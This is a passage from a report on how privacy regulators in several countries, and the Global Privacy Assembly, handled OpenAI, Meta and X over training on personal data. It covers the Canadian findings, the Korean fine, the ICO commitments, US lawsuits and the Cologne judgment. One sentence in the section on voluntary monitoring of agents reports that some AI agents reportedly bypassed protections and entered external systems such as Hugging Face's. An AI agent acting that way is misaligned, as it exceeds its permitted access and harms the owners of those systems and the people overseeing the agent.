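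The federal office's reasons for agreeing support Scassa's criticism. It weighed the risk to individuals against freedom of expression and the needs of business, and gave OpenAI credit for its safeguards. A European regulator would do much the same under the GDPR's legitimate interests test. But real consent depends on what the person has agreed to or would expect, not on the company's commercial needs.

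There are also good arguments for the federal approach. Canadian courts have told the office to interpret PIPEDA with "flexibility, common sense, and pragmatism". Sensitivity is a recognised factor in deciding what form of consent is necessary, and a filter that works makes the remaining data less sensitive. The office also could not order OpenAI to do anything, so rejecting its proposals could have led to years of litigation. Scassa herself sees real value in the negotiated result, and criticises the outdated law more than the commissioner.

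Other developers cannot tell from PIPEDA how good a filter has to be before they can rely on implied consent. The GDPR sets out conditions for legitimate interests in the law itself, whereas Canada's federal office worked out a substitute with one company, based partly on tests it could not check.

The official explanation is most convincing for Quebec's rule on default settings, since section 9.1 specifically requires the most private setting. It is less convincing for retention. All four laws require companies to destroy or anonymise personal information they no longer need, so the federal office and Quebec's authority differed mainly on whether OpenAI had properly disclosed a scientific archive as a purpose, which is closer to a difference of judgement.

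Scassa also points out that, of the statutes involved, only Quebec's has been modernised recently, and that OpenAI fared worst there. This could mean that Quebec's law protects people better against new technology or that it hinders the technology unnecessarily, and the Quebec findings do not settle which. The rule on default settings would still allow OpenAI to train on the chats of users who agree, but documenting consent for every scraped website may be nearly impossible.

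### The debate on reform

Dufresne and Scassa both used the case to call for a new federal law. On 15 June 2026, less than six weeks after the joint report, the government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right. According to *Bill C-36* (2026), by the law firm Fasken, this is the third attempt in six years, and the first two bills died in Parliament.

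*Bill C-36* (2026), by CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that PIPEDA relies heavily on consent, gives the commissioner limited powers and was not designed for AI. The existing law can still produce findings against AI companies. Four days before the government introduced the bill, Dufresne found that Grok's sexual deepfakes broke that law, as The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports.

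The new bill would keep consent as the general rule and add an exception for legitimate interests. The law firm Blaney McMurtry (2026) explains that a company relying on this exception would have to identify and describe its interest and carry out a privacy impact assessment. OpenAI could then argue that its interest in training justified using the forum post, and would not have to claim that the woman had implicitly agreed. An earlier bill, C-27, also contained such an exception, but Scassa thinks it would have been awkward to apply to OpenAI because it depended on what the people concerned would expect.

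A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would also take over from the federal privacy commissioner's office, according to MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada’s proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*. Companies could be fined up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), but the new law is not expected to take effect until about 2030.

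The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues that many of the bill's supposed benefits, including the right to deletion, merely restate protections that have been in federal law for 25 years.

The bill would not amend the laws of British Columbia or Alberta. Scassa says both provinces have been waiting for federal reform before updating their own. If Ottawa adopts a legitimate interests exception and they do not, the federal regulator will have a clear legal basis for accepting scraping for AI training, while the two provinces will still require the consent that OpenAI could not show.

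## OpenAI in South Korea, Japan, Britain and the United States

Italy took 19 months and Canada three years to reach formal decisions on ChatGPT. Other regulators used lighter or quite different measures against OpenAI. South Korea fined the company less than $3,000, and Japan sent it a warning. The British privacy authority obtained commitments from OpenAI and nine other developers. In the United States, several state attorneys general went to court over harm to users.

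### South Korea: a fine for a late report

The March 2023 leak that prompted Italy's investigation also affected 687 ChatGPT subscribers in South Korea. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission opened its own investigation that month, after OpenAI announced the leak and the press reported it. On 27 July 2023 the commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, or $2,829 according to The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users*.

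The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports that the fine was so small because it covered only OpenAI's failure to report the leak within 24 hours of discovering it. After meeting with technical experts, the commission concluded that OpenAI had taken the precautions one could generally expect, so it did not penalise the company for poor security.

The commission also found several shortcomings in ChatGPT's sign-up process. The privacy policy was available only in English, and OpenAI had no separate step for obtaining consent. It did not clearly explain which other companies handled data on its behalf, how it destroyed data, or who represented it in South Korea. It accepted users from the age of 13, but Korean law requires a guardian's consent for anyone under 14.

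OpenAI replied that it was new to running a global service and would work with the commission to comply with Korean law, including amendments due to take effect that September. The commission did not fine it for these shortcomings. It recommended improvements, told the company to inspect its systems and prevent another leak, and said it would check on progress.

Italy's authority found much the same problems as South Korea's with how OpenAI reported the leak, its English-only privacy policy and its handling of young users, so the two differed mainly in the remedy. Italy counted each problem as a violation and included it in its €15 million fine, while South Korea fined OpenAI for the late report and made recommendations on the rest.

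The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the Italian fine also covered OpenAI's legal basis for training and its failure to run an information campaign. The Korean penalty did not concern scraping. The commission can also impose much larger fines. OECD's *OpenAI Fined for ChatGPT Data Breach Exposing South Korean Users' Personal Information* (2023) lists a news report that mentions a Korean fine of 7.4 billion won on Meta, about 2,000 times the OpenAI penalty.

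South Korea reached its decision in four months. It also avoided the problem that later made Italy lose its case, because OpenAI could not move the South Korean case by opening an office in another country. South Korea has one national privacy authority and no one-stop-shop.

### Japan: a warning without a finding

Japan's privacy authority, which has the same English name as South Korea's, published a warning to OpenAI on 2 June 2023, two months after the Italian ban. It acted on concerns about ChatGPT and did not find that the company had broken the law.

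The warning dealt mainly with sensitive information, which in Japanese law includes a person's medical history, criminal record and beliefs. A company generally needs consent to obtain it. Under Japanese law, a company can collect ordinary personal information without consent or anything like a GDPR legal basis, as long as it specifies its purpose and makes it known. The European dispute over legitimate interests therefore hardly arises in Japan.

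The Japanese authority told OpenAI to do the following:

- try to keep sensitive information out of the data it collects for training;
- remove as much as possible of what it has collected anyway, as soon as it can;
- delete any that it still finds, or make the people unidentifiable, before the data goes into a training dataset;
- stop collecting from a particular website if the person concerned or the authority asks, unless it has a good reason not to;
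- refrain from training on sensitive information in chats that users have chosen to keep out of training;
- explain in Japanese, to users and to everyone else whose data it collects, what it uses the data for.

A post on a patients' forum about a woman's epilepsy and her brother's depression would count as medical history. Japanese law has an exception for sensitive information that people have made public themselves. It could cover what the woman wrote about her own illness, but not about her brother's. The European taskforce reached a similar conclusion under the GDPR a year later, although it required clearer proof that the woman had meant to address the general public.

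The Japanese authority added that it might take further measures if new concerns arose, and that it had to weigh privacy against the benefits of generative AI. It does not appear to have announced further action against OpenAI or said whether the company followed the warning. The masking filter OpenAI later built is close to what Japan had asked for, but regulators in several countries were asking for something similar, so it is impossible to say how much the Japanese warning contributed.

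### Britain: commitments from ten developers

Britain's ICO also started with questions to OpenAI. In a letter of 15 June 2023, the ICO (2023) asked how the company protected its models against attacks that reconstruct training data or reveal whether a particular person's data was in it. It also asked how many complaints and data requests OpenAI had received from people in Britain, and how likely children were to use its services. OpenAI had three weeks to answer. In the letter, the ICO mentioned that it might use an Information Notice, a formal demand for information, but it did not accuse the company of a breach.

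The ICO then turned to the whole industry. In 2024 it consulted on how data protection law applies to generative AI and received more than 200 responses. Stephen Almond, then the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, reported in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information* (2024) that the ICO had found "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data.

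In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products. Stan (2026) explains in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, share of the British market and use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into Grok.

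On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that the other ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the changes include clearer information about data use, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and stricter assessments of safeguards. The ICO also expects every developer to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data and to show that its safeguards materially reduce the risk.

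Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users whose data it may hold, and the policy now explains the separate purposes for which Anthropic uses personal data as it develops a model. Apple said it would add details about the purposes of its training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters to its privacy documents, including its legitimate interests assessment.

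Both examples concern what the companies write about their training. Anthropic's new policy may help a woman understand why a developer might have her forum post, if she thinks to look for it, but the policy does not by itself change what Anthropic collects. Apple's fuller assessment gives the ICO more to check, but Apple can expand the assessment without changing its filters.

DeepSeek's presence on the list is surprising because it had told Italy's authority that European law did not apply to it, and British data protection law closely resembles the GDPR. It may have become more willing to cooperate since then, or found the British approach less threatening because a company can make a commitment without admitting a breach or facing a ban.

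### Why the ICO preferred commitments

The ICO describes its approach as "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate". It says it will keep working with developers that engage constructively, and will intervene if a company exposes people to avoidable harm or goes ahead without adequate safeguards. It still uses formal powers against AI companies, as in the Grok investigation.

The way foundation models are trained is a more specific reason. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO thinks current training methods make it technically challenging to comply with British law. The ICO has raised the problem with the government because it thinks industry, regulators and ministers have to solve it together.

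If these difficulties affect every large developer, a finding against OpenAI alone would be hard to justify, and findings against all of them could lead to orders that none could fully carry out. The ICO has not given this as its reason for asking for improvements first, but it would be a good one. The European taskforce, by contrast, had refused in principle to accept technical impossibility as an excuse.

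Politics may also have influenced the ICO's approach. In January 2026 two government ministers asked the ICO to publish, by the end of May, a plan for "enabling safe AI-powered innovation" that built on its earlier commitments to support economic growth (ICO, 2026). The supervision programme was already running, so the request cannot have caused it, but the ICO had little encouragement to switch to fines.

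The ICO's court case over its power to fine Clearview is still unresolved, which is a practical reason for regulators to seek commitments from developers. A developer that agrees to change its privacy policy is unlikely to challenge the regulator's jurisdiction over the change.

The disadvantage is that the public learns very little. The ICO's October report sets out its position on sensitive data and on whether a model can itself contain personal data, but the announcement contains no finding on whether any of the ten companies trained its models lawfully. The announcement also groups changes the companies have made with changes they have only promised. The Canadian authorities, by contrast, published their findings against OpenAI and the deadlines for its promises.

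### Voluntary monitoring of AI agents

The ICO soon took the same approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision. In October it disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, about recent agent tests and deployments. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and entered external systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, warned developers that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

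Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain the following month. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said the office had explained to Meta its legal duties before the launch. Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so the ICO could examine the technology and users' experience of it as the product developed.

OpenAI accepted a similar scheme on 2 December for its "dots", assistants inside ChatGPT that can read a user's email and calendar and act without being asked. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* notes that the ICO used almost the same words as for Muse. Neither statement gives a reporting schedule or a list of what would count as a problem.

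Agents change quickly after release, and these schemes let the regulator follow them from the start. The Canadian authorities, by contrast, published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after OpenAI had retired both. But the ICO has not said that it tested Meta's or OpenAI's product and found it compliant. If either company stopped reporting, the ICO would have to rely on its ordinary powers.

### The United States: consumer protection and the courts

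The United States has no national privacy authority like those in Europe. Much of the official action against OpenAI there has come from consumer protection agencies and state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states. An attorney general can demand documents, but usually needs a court ruling or a settlement to make a company pay or change anything.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, began first. In July 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information. The FTC wanted to know whether the company had used unfair or deceptive practices involving data security or the risk of harm to consumers, including reputational damage from false statements. It also asked for records about the March 2023 leak. More than three years later, the FTC does not appear to have announced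 a complaint, a settlement or the end of the inquiry.

The states began a much larger investigation in June 2026. Alexandru Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating the company. New York's attorney general served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, covering advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, deep-learning models, and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating, took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively".

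Only days earlier, OpenAI had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of $852 billion. The timing may strengthen the states' position, because a company preparing to go public has a strong incentive to settle disputes that could worry investors.

Some states have gone further and sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight state attorneys general on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

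State consumer protection law typically covers claims that a company misled people about a product's safety. To win such a claim, a state has to show what OpenAI told the public and how ChatGPT behaved, but not that OpenAI lacked consent to scrape a forum post. The coalition covers most of the country, so some of the eight states probably belong to it, but a state does not have to be a member to sue.

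OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Those protections may help its case if they were in place when the alleged harm occurred, but any added later would be little evidence of whether its earlier safety claims were true.

These lawsuits do not contradict the European or Canadian decisions. Both sets of regulators worried about children, but the privacy authorities mainly asked how OpenAI had obtained and used personal data, while the American complaints concern what ChatGPT told its users. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents about safety without ruling on its training data.

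### What changed in ChatGPT, and how long it took

| Country | Main action | Time taken | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Temporary ban with conditions | Four weeks | Notice about training, forms for objecting, age question at sign-up |
| South Korea | Fine and recommendations | Four months | Promise to comply with Korean law |
| Japan | Warning | Two months after Italy's ban | No announced change |
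| Britain | Questions, then supervision of ten developers | Three years and four months from the first letter to OpenAI | Changes or promises on transparency, people's rights and safeguards |
| United States, FTC | Demand for information | Running for more than three years, with no announced end | No announced change |
| United States, states | Investigation and lawsuits | Under way since June 2026 | No judgment yet |

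Italy obtained visible changes fastest because OpenAI had suspended its service there and needed the authority to lift its ban. South Korea and Japan acted after OpenAI had made those changes, when users could already keep their chats out of training. The two countries therefore had less to ask for, and their measures look weaker in the table than they might have if they had acted first.

OpenAI may also have made some changes without announcing them. It had promised South Korea that it would comply with local law, and could have translated a policy or adjusted its sign-up process without crediting the commission. The table therefore probably understates what each authority achieved, because it shows only what the authority can demonstrate.

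Britain's approach was slow for OpenAI, but it also covered nine other developers, whereas the Italian and Canadian inquiries into ChatGPT each covered only OpenAI. Its known results are mostly changes to the companies' documents and procedures. The American lawsuits could have a greater effect on ChatGPT, because the complaints concern how it responds to people in distress. If the states win or settle, OpenAI may have to change those responses, but that could take years.

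## Training on users' posts: Meta and X

In 2024 Meta and X both set out to train models on what their users had posted publicly. They already held a huge supply of text and pictures on their own platforms, whereas OpenAI had scraped most of its training text from other people's websites. Both had run their European business from Dublin for years, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission was the lead authority from the start. They could also write beforehand to the people whose posts they planned to use, which a company that scrapes websites usually cannot do.

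### Meta's first attempt

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it wanted to train Llama, its family of language models, on public posts by adults in the EEA. It emailed users in June and planned to start training on the 26th. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a sharply critical account by a German law professor, reports that Meta had hidden the objection form so well that media outlets published instructions for finding it. The campaign group noyb asked authorities in 11 countries to open urgent proceedings.

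The Irish authority raised concerns, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* credits the data protection commissioner of Hamburg, where Meta has its German office, with supporting the Irish effort. Neither regulator had issued an order or decided whether the plan was lawful. At the end of June, the Hamburg office noted that the question of the legal basis "remains open" (HmbBfDI, 2024).

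### Brazil's order and Britain's decision not to block

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's privacy authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' data for AI training or face a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Brazilian law, like the GDPR, recognises legitimate interests as a legal basis for using personal data, but the authority's preliminary view was that it could not cover sensitive data, which public posts were likely to contain. The authority also doubted that people who had posted for friends and family, some of them years earlier, could have expected their posts to be used to train AI. It thought Meta had made it too difficult to object and had not protected children's data.

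Meta submitted a compliance plan, and the authority lifted the suspension on 30 August. The company promised to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and leave out the data of under-18s for the time being. These promises did much less to protect sensitive data, since details of illnesses or political opinions would remain in the posts of adults who never filled in the form.

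Britain's ICO had also asked Meta to wait. In September 2024 Meta announced that it would go ahead there, with a simpler objection form and more time to object. The ICO said that it had not approved the training but would monitor the rollout, and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate compliance. British law has almost the same rule on legitimate interests as the GDPR, yet Meta could proceed in Britain months before it could in the EEA.

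### X's undertaking to the Irish High Court

X gave its users no comparable warning. According to Pesch, they mostly found out from a viral post that X was training Grok on their posts by default. On 6 August 2024 the Irish authority applied to the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order against X, a power it had never used before as a lead authority. X had introduced an opt-out only after it began training, so it had used many people's posts before they could refuse.

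Two days later X agreed to suspend its use of EEA users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August to train Grok. On 4 September it made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case. The Irish authority had stopped the use of this data within a month, but the judges never considered whether X had a legal basis for using it. The undertaking also did not cover posts that X processed later.

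In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully and transparently used EEA users' public posts to train Grok. It does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The 2026 investigations of Grok's sexualised images are separate.

### When a model counts as anonymous

On the day the X case ended, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. Any national authority can request one on a question of general importance, and the Irish authority told the Board that national authorities had no common position. The Board had eight weeks to respond but extended the deadline because the subject was complex. It adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December.

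The Irish authority first asked whether a trained model still contains personal data. If it does not, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. Researchers have made language models reproduce parts of their training data, even though the models keep no archive of posts. The Board concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights.

Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from it, or that a user could obtain such data through questions, deliberately or by accident. This must hold for every person whose data the developer used. An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, and the developer has to document its tests.

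Llama would probably struggle to pass the Board's test. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so outsiders can attack them with any method, whereas the Board allows for less testing of a model that only a company's employees can reach. Pesch points to studies that extracted training data from Llama models in 2023 and 2025. Hamburg's commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models are not personal data. Two people who attended a court hearing in May 2025 told Pesch that the commissioner abandoned that view there.

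### Legitimate interests, worked on Meta's case

The Board kept the three-step test that the ChatGPT taskforce had used, and a developer has to pass every step.

1. **Interest.** It must be lawful, clearly described and real. The Board itself gives a conversational assistant as an example. Meta wanted to build one that could answer questions in chats, plan a holiday or help write a text, and that knew regional customs. This step caused Meta little trouble.
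2. **Necessity.** There must be no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose just as well, and the amount of personal data must be proportionate. Meta argued that it needed European posts to learn European languages and customs. Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI* reports the reply of noyb's founder, Max Schrems, that Meta could ask for consent, and that a tenth of its roughly 400 million European users would be plenty.
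3. **Balancing.** In weighing the developer's interest against people's rights, an authority considers how sensitive the data is, whether people could have expected this use, and what the developer has done to reduce the harm.

Schrems' figure is an estimate, and people who consent may differ from those who do not. But Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knew whether social media posts would improve Llama much. If the posts hardly improved it, Meta would have a weak case for needing so many.

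In the third step, a line in a privacy policy is not enough to show that people expected the training, and safeguards that the GDPR already requires do not count in a developer's favour. One of those requirements is the right to object. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The Board suggested that developers could offer an unconditional opt-out before training starts, which would count as an additional safeguard. Meta let its users object before it started training.

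Suppose the woman with epilepsy had written about herself and her brother on a public Facebook page as well as on the patients' forum. Meta can notify her, and she can object or make the post private. Her brother may have no account and may never learn of the post. If he does learn of it, he has to ask her to act. Meta's opt-out therefore strengthens its case in the balancing test a great deal for her data but very little for his.

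### If a developer trained unlawfully

According to the Board, an authority that finds a developer had no legal basis can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. A developer may be able to avoid the harshest order by retraining.

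How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data. If Meta had trained Llama unlawfully and continued to run it, an authority would have to decide case by case whether the original breach also made the later use unlawful. Another company deploying Llama would have to check appropriately whether Meta had trained it lawfully, and in particular whether an authority or court had found a breach. If Meta had made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to its operation, and the original breach would not make its later use unlawful.

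A small firm that builds a product on Llama can look up a published decision, but it cannot easily judge Meta's filters for itself. Regulators prefer to negotiate changes, and when a lead authority ends its discussions without any finding, the firm has nothing official to rely on.

The EDPB left the most contested judgements to the national authorities, which decide whether a particular model is anonymous, how to weigh the developer's interests against people's rights, and which remedy is proportionate. The Board also left several subjects out of its analysis, including sensitive data, where it only recalled a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item makes the processing unlawful unless an exception applies. Taken literally, this could rule out almost any large collection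 of public posts.

### Meta's restart in Europe

After the opinion, Meta gave the Irish authority a revised plan. The authority collected comments from its European counterparts and made recommendations. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the resulting changes. Meta notified users again, gave them more time, and made the objection form easier to use and available in its apps. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and blocking personal data in the model's answers. The authority required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

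The statement contains no finding that the training was lawful. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, inferred that the authority did not object to Meta's plan, including its reliance on legitimate interests. Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court* reported that the authority had decided Meta had a legitimate interest. Barczentewicz's reading fits the text better. Other authorities were less comfortable with the plan. In April 2025, IDPC's *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, a notice from Malta's authority, warned of "serious data protection and privacy concerns".

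The Irish Data Protection Commission later dealt with LinkedIn in much the same way. *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) says that LinkedIn announced its plans eight months before it meant to start training, and that the authority identified risks and recommended changes. This procedure lets the regulator influence a company's plans while they can still be changed, but users do not learn whether it would have found a breach. The authority does not appear to have published Meta's October report or any finding based on it.

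### Hamburg's procedure and the Cologne judgment

The Irish authority issued its statement on Meta the night before a hearing in Cologne. On 12 May 2025 a German consumer organisation had asked the city's Higher Regional Court to ban the training before it began. The organisation could act without a privacy authority because the GDPR's one-stop-shop divides work among regulators and does not stop a qualified organisation from suing in the country where the affected people live.

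The court heard Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs. According to the judgment published by the claimant, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, he accepted that Meta could in principle rely on legitimate interests and generally needed the data. He had doubts about especially intrusive details such as credit card numbers and number plates. He also distinguished improving an existing service, which users might expect, from developing a separate model that anyone can use.

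*Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported the same day that Fuchs had sent Meta a formal letter. The letter could lead to an urgent procedure under Article 66 of the GDPR, which would have let him stop the training in Germany for up to three months. It concerned older posts, which was consistent with his view in court that users had to expect the training only from about 27 May 2025, the day Meta planned to begin.

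The court rejected the consumer organisation's application on 23 May. It agreed with Fuchs that Meta had a legitimate interest and, after hearing that Meta would remove direct identifiers, found no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta persuaded the judges that it had considered artificially generated data and found it less suitable. The claimant wanted Meta to show that it needed every single item. The judges thought that no developer could meet that standard, which would make legitimate interests useless as a legal basis for AI training.

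The judges assessed users' expectations by reference to 26 June 2024, the date Meta had first planned to start training. People who posted about themselves after that date had to expect the training. Those who had posted earlier did not, but they could make their posts private or object, and the judges considered about six weeks enough time to decide.

They acknowledged that this reasoning does not work for the woman's brother, and that no one can object to the use of posts from the accounts of schools, clubs and other institutions. They still found in Meta's favour, because the posts were already public, Meta would remove names and similar identifiers, and a model is unlikely to reproduce a detail that appears only once among so much data. The last reason is plausible for an average post, but less reassuring for someone whose relatives have written about him many times.

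### The problem of sensitive data

The court was sure that the dataset would contain sensitive data. It accepted that a user who mentions her own illness in a public post has manifestly made it public. The ChatGPT taskforce had warned that public access alone does not prove that a person intended to make the data public, but the court thought that the average user of a public account must know that anyone can read their posts and that search engines can find them.

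That exception could not cover the brother, so the court relied on an earlier Court of Justice ruling that search engine operators have to examine sensitive data in their results only after a person complains. It reasoned by analogy that the ban on using his health data applies to untargeted AI training only once he asks Meta to leave his data out. It also argued that EU lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI, knew that models need enormous datasets, and could not have intended to make such training impossible.

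This is the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine can remove a link after a complaint, but Meta cannot easily remove a post from a model it has already trained, as the judges conceded. Verbraucherzentrale NRW's copy of the judgment shows that they left open whether the Court of Justice should decide the question in a full trial. Reading the law literally is also hard to accept, because a single passing mention of someone else's illness could make an entire dataset unlawful.

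Pesch also objects that the judgment never mentions Llama, so the judges may not have understood that Meta was training a general-purpose model. Her two sources told her that the judges had sounded critical of Meta during the six-hour hearing, especially about combining data from Facebook and Instagram, which the claimant said broke the EU's Digital Markets Act. The next day the judges held that the act covers only the deliberate linking of data about the same person. One of the sources worked with the claimant's side, and judges are free to change their minds, so the reversal is not evidence of outside pressure. Her point about Llama is more serious, because the risk to people depends on what others can do with the model.

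### Fewer conflicts between regulators, more in court

Fuchs dropped his urgent procedure on 27 May, the day Meta began training. Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order against initiating* reports that he did so in agreement with the other German authorities, citing the Cologne ruling and the need for a consistent European approach. He told Computer Weekly that he still believed the training should stop and expected the Court of Justice to decide the matter eventually.

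The lead authority and the common opinion gave Meta one timetable for the whole EEA, which OpenAI had not had in 2023. They also gave the authorities a shared method, and even Hamburg's disagreement with Meta narrowed mainly to older posts and particular kinds of data. But neither led to a decision on whether the training was lawful.

These bodies relied partly on one another's cautious positions. The Irish authority had not prohibited the training because it wanted to observe the results first, and the Cologne judges took this as agreement with their own assessment. They also said the EDPB had spent months developing safeguards with Meta's project in mind, although the Board had only offered general examples for authorities to assess case by case. Hamburg then cited the Cologne judgment as a reason to stop its own proceedings. Their apparent consensus rests on one urgent ruling, in which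 Meta had to show only that its account of the facts was more likely true than not.

In June 2025, a Dutch foundation, SOMI, also asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training. The judges dismissed the request in August because SOMI had known of the plan since April and had waited too long. MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025) summarises SOMI's statement that the ruling nevertheless supports its view that Meta broke the GDPR. This is the losing party's interpretation of a ruling made on procedural grounds. The group noyb planned an EU-wide case and warned that Meta could face damages claims from up to 400 million users.

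In a proposed class action in Illinois over facial data in Facebook and Instagram photographs, Meta argues that the users cannot show it trained on their particular pictures, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. The German consumer organisation did not have to prove this, because it challenged the practice as a whole.

### Writing AI training into the GDPR

The European Commission proposed a legislative answer in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new article would state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Companies would still have to show that they need the data and that people's rights, particularly children's, do not outweigh the company's interest. They would also have to limit the data they use, inform people better, and give them an unconditional right to object. The EDPB had suggested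 such an opt-out only as an additional safeguard.

The proposal would also create an exception for sensitive data that remains in a dataset despite a developer's efforts to avoid it. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep the data out of the model's answers. Courts could then apply a written rule to the brother's illness instead of relying on an analogy with search engines, as the Cologne judges did.

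The member states kept the provision on legitimate interests in their common position of October 2026, but the European Parliament has not yet settled its position. Even if the amendment passes, regulators could still disagree about necessity, older posts and the quality of a filter. The amendment would not normally determine whether Meta and X complied with the GDPR as it stood when they trained their models.

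## Joint statements by privacy authorities worldwide

Unlike the European authorities that dealt with Meta's training plans, privacy authorities worldwide do not share a single law or board. But since 2023 they have published a series of joint positions on AI. Most come from the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of privacy authorities, or from groups of its members.

### How the Global Privacy Assembly works

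The Global Privacy Assembly dates from 1979, according to *45th Global Privacy Assembly*, a page by CNIL, France's privacy authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) reports more than 140 member authorities from over 90 countries. Some are provincial or regional offices, such as British Columbia's. Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, chairs the Assembly, and the Philippine privacy authority runs its secretariat, according to the Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026).

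Members adopt resolutions once a year in a session open only to them and a few official observers. One authority usually sponsors a draft and others co-sponsor it. A resolution records a common position but is not law. The Assembly cannot investigate or fine a company, or overrule a member whose decision departs from a resolution.

The Assembly's International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group, which authorities join voluntarily, has coordinated joint statements on scraping and on AI-generated images. A joint statement represents only the authorities that sign it, whereas a resolution is the position of the whole Assembly. An authority might not sign because it disagrees, because its law does not cover the subject, or because it could not get approval in time, so a missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement.

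### The first texts on generative AI

The privacy authorities of the G7 countries, a smaller group outside the Assembly, were the first to take a joint position. They met in Tokyo in June 2023, less than three months after Italy banned ChatGPT. Schlegel's *G7 DPAs define priorities for the coming year* lists the participants as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, the United States and the EU.

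The G7 data protection and privacy authorities said in their *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) that existing law already applied to generative AI. They told developers to build in privacy protection from the design stage and to document their choices in an impact assessment. They also listed concerns, including the legal authority for training on personal information, attacks that extract training data from a model, and false statements about people.

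The group mentioned Italy's suspension of ChatGPT but did not say whether Italy was right or whether other countries should do the same. It also named legal authority as a concern without explaining what kind of authority would be enough.

The Global Privacy Assembly went into more detail that October in its *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, sponsored the resolution. The 19 co-sponsors included five authorities that had already addressed ChatGPT: those of Italy, South Korea, Japan and Britain, and Canada's federal office. Ireland's authority and the American FTC were not among the sponsors.

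The members agreed on nine principles. Developers should establish that a system is legal and safe before launching it, and carry out an impact assessment before training on personal data. They should document the sources of their datasets and how they filtered them, and allow external audits. An authority can enforce these principles only if its own law contains them. When OpenAI later refused to let the Canadian investigators examine its systems, the resolution gave them no power to compel access.

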